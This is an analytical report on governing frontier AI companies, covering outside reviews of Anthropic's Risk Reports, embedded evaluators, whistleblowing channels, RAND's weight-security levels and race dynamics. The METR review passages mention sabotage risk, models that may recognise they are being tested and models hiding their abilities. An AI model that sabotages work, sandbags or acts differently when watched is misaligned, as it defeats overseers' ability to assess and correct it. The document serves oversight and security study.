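The best evidence on whether a strong risk function reduces danger comes from finance. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied about 70 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from the mid-1990s to 2010. They scored the standing of each company's risk managers based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

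They then measured tail risk, the losses a company suffers when things go very badly, as the average return on its stock during the worst 5 percent of trading days each year. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious leaders might both pay a risk officer well and avoid reckless loans, in which case the officer would deserve little credit for the safer lending. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. But this method can't rule out that a new chief executive brought in both a stronger risk officer and a safer strategy.

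The score measured the risk officer's rank and pay as well as whether the job existed. An AI company's board should therefore not expect the same benefit if it appoints a risk officer far below the other executives in rank and pay.

The comparison between banks and AI companies is weaker in other ways. Banks see loans go bad every month and can learn from small losses, but an AI company may get no warning of how large a catastrophe could be. Bank risk managers also had an easier case to make, because the losses Ellul and Yerramilli measured fell on stockholders. A risk officer at an AI company who protected only stockholders would ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe.

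### Outside review of Risk Reports

Anthropic also lets outsiders comment on its Risk Reports. Its RSP requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-R&D threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much.

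Since April 29, 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if neither condition applies. The review can be private, so trustees who doubt a report can get a second opinion without a public dispute.

Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic proposes the reviewers and consults its board, but since April the Trust has had to approve them, which makes this one of the few decisions by management that the trustees can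 veto directly.

Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Directors may therefore wait up to 37 days for an outside opinion on a report that executives have already approved. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

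Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may not publish confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size, but they can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the company's redactions were reasonable and whether any disagreement depends on the redacted material.

### What reviewers have found

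METR has carried out several of these reviews. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a company tried to game the review.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but raised two major objections. It considered the alignment tests weaker evidence than Anthropic did, because the model might recognise that it was being tested. It also said Anthropic had given too little evidence of the limits on what the model could do by itself, relying mainly on a small survey of employees. METR found the five redactions reasonable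 and said they had little influence on its conclusions.

METR examined that kind of survey more closely in May, when it reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's first full Risk Report. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. METR pointed out that someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

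Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had wrongly counted this person as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

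The mistake shows how an outside reviewer can help a board. A director who read the February report would have believed that the employees were unanimous, and would have had no reason to ask for the survey forms. Anthropic agreed to correct the statement.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) cites METR's own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it would never exist for a model that a company used only internally.

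The review was also slow and depended on Anthropic's goodwill. METR started on March 6 and published on May 8. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, though it did neither. METR said it wanted to limit such control to redactions in future.

The Trust had its new powers by August but did not ask for a review of that month's Risk Report. Mowshowitz wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at least request one next time. METR did review the report's section on automated R&D, but Anthropic's management would have had much less control over a review that the trustees had requested.

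### Evaluators with desks at the company

Reviewers of a finished report can only judge what its authors put in it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He said that Anthropic would do so whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

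Six METR employees had moved in by mid-October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators in this position can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the employees involved. For example, they could have seen firsthand how Anthropic followed up its survey.

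Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's conclusions in its arrangement with METR. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic used its power to redact on METR's October study of the company's research pace, saying that the evidence it removed could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that the missing material mattered. The public must take much of the study on trust, but directors have a right to see their own company's records, so they need not. The study may also have had some effect, since Anthropic declared the automated-R&D threshold met five days after it came out.

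Sceptics argue that evaluators who rely on a company's permission cannot hold it to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants.

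Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank's government supervisors, since Anthropic could end its access. The RSP's conflict rules also exclude housemates but not close friends. However, METR's record is better than this criticism implies, because it has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion. Ending METR's access would also embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection as long as people are paying attention.

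Money is a more serious problem for Accenture. Anthropic pays the firm to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic adds in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it gains when they trust the models.

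Research on pollution suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so pooled pay alone might achieve less. An AI evaluator's judgment is also much harder to recheck than an emissions reading.

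Pooled money would not create more qualified people. Few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, and AI companies compete to hire them. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help it recruit. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary security auditors can check access controls and monitoring, which leaves the specialists free to examine the models.

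Each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets will leak, so evaluators who have the same access as employees need the same security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What employees can tell the board

Employees usually know about a problem before any auditor does. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. A March 2026 update also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which may suit people who have concerns but aren't ready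 to accuse anyone.

The board receives a quarterly update on employee reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate. It hears about a report sooner only if the company finds that the report is true and involves a material safety risk, so management decides what is urgent. If an employee reports a problem just after a quarterly update, directors may not hear of it for about three months. A company that releases a major model every 110 days or so could launch one during that wait. A board could fix the delay with little effort by having every report copied to one director when it arrives.

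Anthropic also protects against a misleading Risk Report by requiring that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, since any of them could notice if the public version hid something important. Until July 2026, all employees with regular clearance received it. Anthropic narrowed the group because it was growing quickly and some of the material was very sensitive. The other employees still get a version with few redactions. Two hundred readers are enough to make a cover-up risky, but the change excludes some people who might have spotted an error in their own field.

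Former employees can speak to the public if their contracts allow it. In 2024, after an outcry, OpenAI released former employees from exit terms under which they could lose stock they had already earned if they criticised the company. Anthropic now promises not to impose any non-disparagement agreement that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone who signs an Anthropic agreement with a non-disparagement clause must remain free to disclose that the clause exists. Confidentiality duties still apply, so a former employee could say that a report was misleading but might not be able to publish the evidence. Some state laws also protect whistleblowers.

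### Checking procedure and checking danger

A company can pass a procedural audit by following every step of a weak safety framework. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy states that this review does not cover "substantive outcomes".

In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its first year under its safety policy. It disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Any auditor could have caught the delay, but only someone who understood the tests would have recognised that methods were missing. That omission was potentially more dangerous, because it can make a capable model look harmless.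 Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk.

Expert reviewers can examine an argument closely without learning what it omits. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on the platforms where contractors chatted with its models. Its February 2026 Risk Report, published while the filters were still off, did not cover those platforms. METR's review of that report covered automated R&D but not the sections on biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that other, similar problems remain undiscovered. An internal auditor without scientific training could have found the problem by listing every place where the company's models were running and checking whether the filters were on.

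## Protecting model weights from theft by states

A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't recall it. Even a careful release decision by the directors doesn't bind whoever holds the stolen weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words.

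A state can still steal a model that a company withholds from release. Suppose a board refuses to release a model because, even with filters, release would add a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The company keeps the model on its servers, where a state has a 10 percent chance of stealing it. If the state's unfiltered copy would carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, storing the model adds a 0.2 percent risk, twice the risk the board refused to take. The directors might not learn of the theft, because advanced attackers often stay in a system undetected for years.

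### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They estimated which attackers could use each one, then assigned defences to five levels, each of which includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main protections it adds |
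|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates, limits on who can reach sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, a programme to detect insider threats |
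| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware, advanced checks on insiders |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

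Many of these measures reduce the number of routes to the weights, since a company gains little from guarding its main copy if it leaves another on a poorly protected server. From SL3 upwards, even authorised employees work with the weights only through restricted software, so a researcher could run an approved experiment on a model without being able to download it. SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who takes over the rest of the machine still can't read them.

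Frontier models' weights are so large that limiting the rate of outgoing data can make them slow to steal. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The model could still send out a great many written answers, because text takes up little space. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

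RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30 percent chance of getting past any one layer, two layers would cut the chance of reaching the weights to 9 percent, four to 0.8 percent and eight to less than 0.01 percent. But a state can try more than once, and in 20 separate attempts it would have about a 15 percent chance of getting through four layers at least once. Real layers are also seldom fully independent, since one employee with enough access may be able to bypass several.

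These levels are informed estimates, and RAND does not present them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the protections of SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Why the upper levels slow research

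RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, because the security team must examine every remaining route to the weights, often by hand. Some of the experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access, while others considered such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

SL5 would change daily work even more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

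In this design, a company develops its most sensitive models entirely on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay on that network in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The enclaves run only code that has passed tests and carries a valid signature, so a researcher who can now change a few lines and rerun an experiment within minutes might have to wait for a review. To train one model across several sites, the company would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge could make such training infeasible.

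A model on an isolated network can't serve customers over the internet. According to the draft, though, a company close to automating its own research will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If so, the company could isolate that model and sell access to weaker ones. This would suit a company that already keeps some models for internal use, but its executives would have to give up the revenue from selling access to its best model.

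### Where companies need government help

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. One reason is that a private employer can interview an applicant's references but can't match a government clearance investigation or consult classified intelligence about foreign recruiters. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

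Hardware is another obstacle because chipmakers need years to add security features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still in design. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, and that chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attack. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head contributed to the draft, but neither company has promised to follow it.

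Government involvement doesn't guarantee that model weights will be safe. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), American officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI tool to get into sensitive CIA and FBI networks. If hackers can breach agencies with cleared staff and long experience of espionage, a company should not assume that adopting those agencies' methods will be enough. RAND says that protecting weights is much harder for a company whose own country's intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

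### What companies promise

By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, 11 of which covered the security of weights, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Their promises on weight security varied widely in strength.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "appropriate security controls" while the company is developing a model with High capabilities, but it doesn't tie them to RAND's levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework does use the levels, recommending about SL2 for a model that could help with biological weapons and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research, though it addressed these recommendations to the whole field. Meta said in 2025 that it would protect its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets cost limit security. xAI's framework that year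 aimed to stop only motivated thieves without state backing.

Anthropic's promises have changed the most. On May 14, 2025, it revised its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. The standard already excluded protection against states that specifically targeted the company. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that standard. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so the revision left Anthropic's target below SL3 in this important respect.

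Until February 2026, the RSP also required at least protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The current version instead recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at two of its thresholds, novel weapons and automated R&D. Anthropic's own plan at the automated-R&D threshold is to complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects, which explore unusual ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. The company also publishes security goals in a roadmap, but describes them as "not hard commitments". If it misses one, the RSP requires it to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report.

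Anthropic argues that one company can't reduce global risk alone if its competitors take fewer precautions. This argument has some force for theft, because a state that wants a frontier model can target the least protected of several similar ones. It is weaker when one company's model is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get a comparable model elsewhere. The RSP makes an exception for that case. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model beyond the automated-R&D threshold, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.

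Anthropic met that threshold in November 2026, so by its own recommendation it should have security close to SL4. Amodei said protecting weights was one reason for delaying the company's next training run.

### The level companies have reached

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier described frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

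Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but an outsider may overlook serious weaknesses as well as good defences.

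The dispute matters less because Anthropic does not claim to be secure against states. Its August Risk Report excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that use previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The assessments do not settle how close the two companies are to SL3, but neither they nor Anthropic's own account suggests that either has reached SL4. No comparable assessment of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to be public.

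A break-in at OpenAI is further evidence of this. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into the company's systems that September. They reached its internal code repository and then reported the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Access to a code repository doesn't necessarily give access to the weights, and a well-designed system would keep the two separate. But SL4 is meant to stop attackers far more capable than three people with a commercial AI model.

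Outsiders have warned about this problem for years. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, had found some leading laboratories very poorly protected against espionage. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the dangers of AI. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

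### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health care security

Other industries have faced the problem of getting private companies to pay for security that mainly protects outsiders. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares how governments and industry groups dealt with it in seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in fields that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on earlier research and interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

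They found that effective systems had four elements:

- an overseer with enough authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- checks on whether companies meet them, such as audits
- consequences for companies that don't, such as fines or the loss of a benefit

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. It also helped to match the requirements to each company's risk and resources and to consult the companies affected. The study compares cases and does not measure how many thefts each system prevented, so it is more useful for learning how to get companies to follow rules than for judging whether the rules would stop a determined state.

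Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI security. Congress could pass binding standards for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, penalties and government teams that try to break in. The government could instead make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies that volunteer. Or companies could continue to regulate themselves while the government shares intelligence and gives them access to its vetting and intrusion testing.

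The researchers do not recommend a single option. They expect binding standards to provide the most security and the best chance of stopping states, at the highest cost to companies. Self-regulation costs companies the least but would probably leave security uneven across the industry. They say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become, and that strict government standards may be justified if it could cause catastrophe. By that reasoning, companies' own published warnings about catastrophic risk provide much of the argument for binding standards.

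### What a board can do without waiting for a law

A board can build most of the four elements into its own company by setting a security requirement, paying for it, having someone check that it is met, and attaching a consequence to failure. Directors can use RAND's security levels to state the requirement without choosing the technical measures themselves.

| Task for the board | What it would involve | Closest known practice |
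|---|---|---|
| Set a level and a date | For example, SL4 before training starts on a model that could automate AI research | Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but has set itself no date |
| Fund it | A budget for several years that executives can't cut without the board's consent | Anthropic says it is investing heavily, but no such guarantee is public |
| Commission intrusion tests | An outside team that the board hires and that reports to it directly | OpenAI's framework calls for outside security audits, but not for auditors who answer to the board |
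| Receive incident reports | Prompt notice of every serious break-in or near miss | Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reported RSP violations, and prompt notice of confirmed ones that pose a material safety risk |
| Refuse to train or store a model that outruns its protection | A rule that work stops until security catches up | OpenAI's framework bars further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

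No frontier company appears to have adopted all five, and none has publicly committed to reaching SL4 by a fixed date. Anthropic sends its security roadmap to its board and the Trust, so both can see whether it is meeting its goals. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could presumably demand stronger protection of weights.

The date when a company expects to be ready to train a dangerous model matters because the slowest security work has to start first. Suppose a board expects that date to be 18 months away, and a data centre secure enough to hold the model takes 24 months to build. If the directors order it now, they have to postpone training by six months. If they wait a year, the delay will be 18 months, and the pressure to train without adequate protection will be much greater.

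If a hired team reaches the weights in an intrusion test, the company has missed its security target, but if the team fails, a state with far more people and money might still succeed. From SL3 upwards, RAND therefore calls for elite outside testers who have access to the company's designs and code and also test what an insider could do. Between tests, directors can ask, for example, how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can reach them, and whether either number has risen since the last meeting.

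Refusing to train or store a model is the hardest task, because it stops work on the company's most valuable product. METR found that eight of the 12 frameworks in force in late 2025 contained conditions for halting development. The eight included Anthropic's but not xAI's, and two months later Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause. A board could instead allow training only inside facilities that met the security target. If a finished model proved more dangerous than expected, the board could order employees to take the weights offline until the company improved its security.

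Directors may also have to undergo vetting. RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence. If a company screened its engineers but not its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, a state could still gain influence through the board.

### Copying a model without stealing its weights

A company that protects its weights can still lose much of what makes them valuable through distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on the answers of the company's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accuse six AI companies based in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The copier gets the answers through the same service that customers use, so companies have to look for suspicious patterns of use. But the copier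 still has to pay for training and learns only what the answers reveal.

Research methods are even harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a useful technique in a short conversation or pick it up from a glance at a screen. The study lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting it. A state that learned how a company trained its model would still need data and computing power to build its own version. Stolen weights would give it a working model at once, so protecting them remains more urgent.

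### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Strict security could leave only a few people with access to the most capable models. If those people needed government clearance, officials would gain influence over who may work on advanced AI and could exclude their critics. OpenAI raises a related concern in its cybersecurity action plan, which opposes limiting frontier hacking capabilities to a few selected organisations, because hospitals, banks and software makers need them for defence.

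A company can protect its model's weights without restricting who uses the model. Millions of people can send questions to a model whose weights only a few dozen employees can reach. Most tests for dangerous capabilities also work without direct access to the weights. Securing the weights conflicts more with giving people access at SL5, where the model sits on an isolated network, and in research on the model's internal workings, which requires direct access to the weights. Outside researchers could do that research inside the secure facility, but only if the company let them in.

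Security can also weaken scrutiny by a company's own staff, because dividing up information leaves fewer employees able to see that something is wrong. Anthropic has already narrowed the group that must receive its unredacted Risk Reports, partly because the material is sensitive. A board can reduce this effect by setting separate access rules for model weights and safety findings, since many people who don't need to be able to copy a model can safely read about how it failed a test.

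Well-designed controls can also restrain a company's leaders. Anthropic recommends that companies restrict what any employee, including the chief executive, can do with models past the automated-R&D threshold. If two people must approve every sensitive operation, an executive can't secretly remove a model's filters for private use.

Weak security would not distribute power more fairly, because a state that stole a model would probably keep it for its own agencies. A company that wants everyone to have a model can publish the weights, a decision its directors can debate and take responsibility for. RAND's security levels don't cover models with published weights, since there is no point in guarding a model that anyone can download.

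## Keeping competition from overriding caution

A board with good information and well-guarded servers can still decide to hurry because its directors fear that a less careful rival will otherwise develop the same capabilities first. If every company reasons this way, they may all move faster than any of them would like.

### Why two careful companies might both rush

Suppose two companies are each about to train a more dangerous model. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready, or it can rush. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, including its profits and its share of any harm.

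| | Company B waits | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| Company A rushes | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by rushing and 8 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by waiting. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both rush and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

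A public mission doesn't necessarily protect a board from competitive pressure. If the directors believe the world would be worse off with a reckless rival leading the field, the mission itself gives them a reason to rush.

Now suppose A pledges to wait unless it detects B rushing, in which case A will rush too. A detects rushing with probability q. If B rushes, it gets 5 when A detects it and 10 when A doesn't, for an average of 5q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 5q. B gets 8 by waiting, so waiting is better for B only if q is greater than 0.4.

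False alarms make this harder. When B waits, A may wrongly accuse it of rushing and rush in response. If this happens with probability f, B's average result from waiting falls to 8 − 5f, and waiting is better for B only if q exceeds f by more than 0.4. If A catches 60 percent of real rushing but also raises a false alarm 30 percent of the time when B waits, the difference is only 0.3, so B will rush.

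B must also believe A's pledge. If B waits, A gets 10 by breaking the pledge and 8 by keeping it, so B has little reason to trust a pledge that A's chief executive can drop overnight. B would have more reason to trust one that only A's directors could revoke, especially if investors did not choose those directors.

### More companies and more knowledge

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random from a fixed range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

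A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the follower will accept any risk to win. The leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without letting the follower overtake it by cutting its own safety, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. The follower could still win by cutting its safety to just below 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own, and the leader's win is about twice as likely to be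 safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can both make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that knowledge increases the danger. Suppose skill ranges from 0 to 1, enmity is 1, and neither of two teams knows its own skill or the other's. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they know both skill levels, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Teams that know the race is close can see how much they could gain from a small cut in safety.

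The model assumes a single winner and a single choice of safety level, and it leaves out laws and agreements. Real companies release many AI models, share the market and learn from one another's accidents. The percentages therefore show only the direction of each factor's effect. They still show that making companies more open involves a tradeoff, because knowing how carefully a rival behaves makes a conditional pledge easier to enforce, but information about its models' capabilities may intensify the race.

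### Anthropic's switch to conditional promises

Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, which it dropped in February 2026, always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to act.

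The old policy thus resembled A's pledge to wait unless it caught B rushing. The rewrite reversed the default, so Anthropic now promises a lower level of protection for future models, and more only if its competitors are also careful or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

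The policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct affects what Anthropic must do. In the first two, a "highly capable" model means one past the automated-R&D threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it has one or loses its lead |
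| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company's safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic met the automated-R&D threshold in November 2026, so the first two rows may matter already or soon. But Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to show. Strong evidence about every competitor is at least as hard to get, because some of them publish so little.

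In terms of the game, the new policy treats a rival that can't prove it is waiting much like one that is rushing. If careful rivals can prove they are waiting only 30 percent of the time, the false-alarm rate is 70 percent, and even perfect detection of real rushing gives them too little reason to wait.

Anthropic can still pause when none of the three situations applies. It made this explicit in April 2026, and its policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

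### When the argument is that others are doing it anyway

Anthropic may also conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and still go ahead because its models add little to that risk. In its Risk Report, the company must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how much the comparison mattered to its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

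If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report, so the trustees can veto going ahead, which they otherwise cannot do. The rule is weak because the policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role", and the executives who write and approve the report make that judgment first. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in August 2026, so the rule has probably not applied yet.

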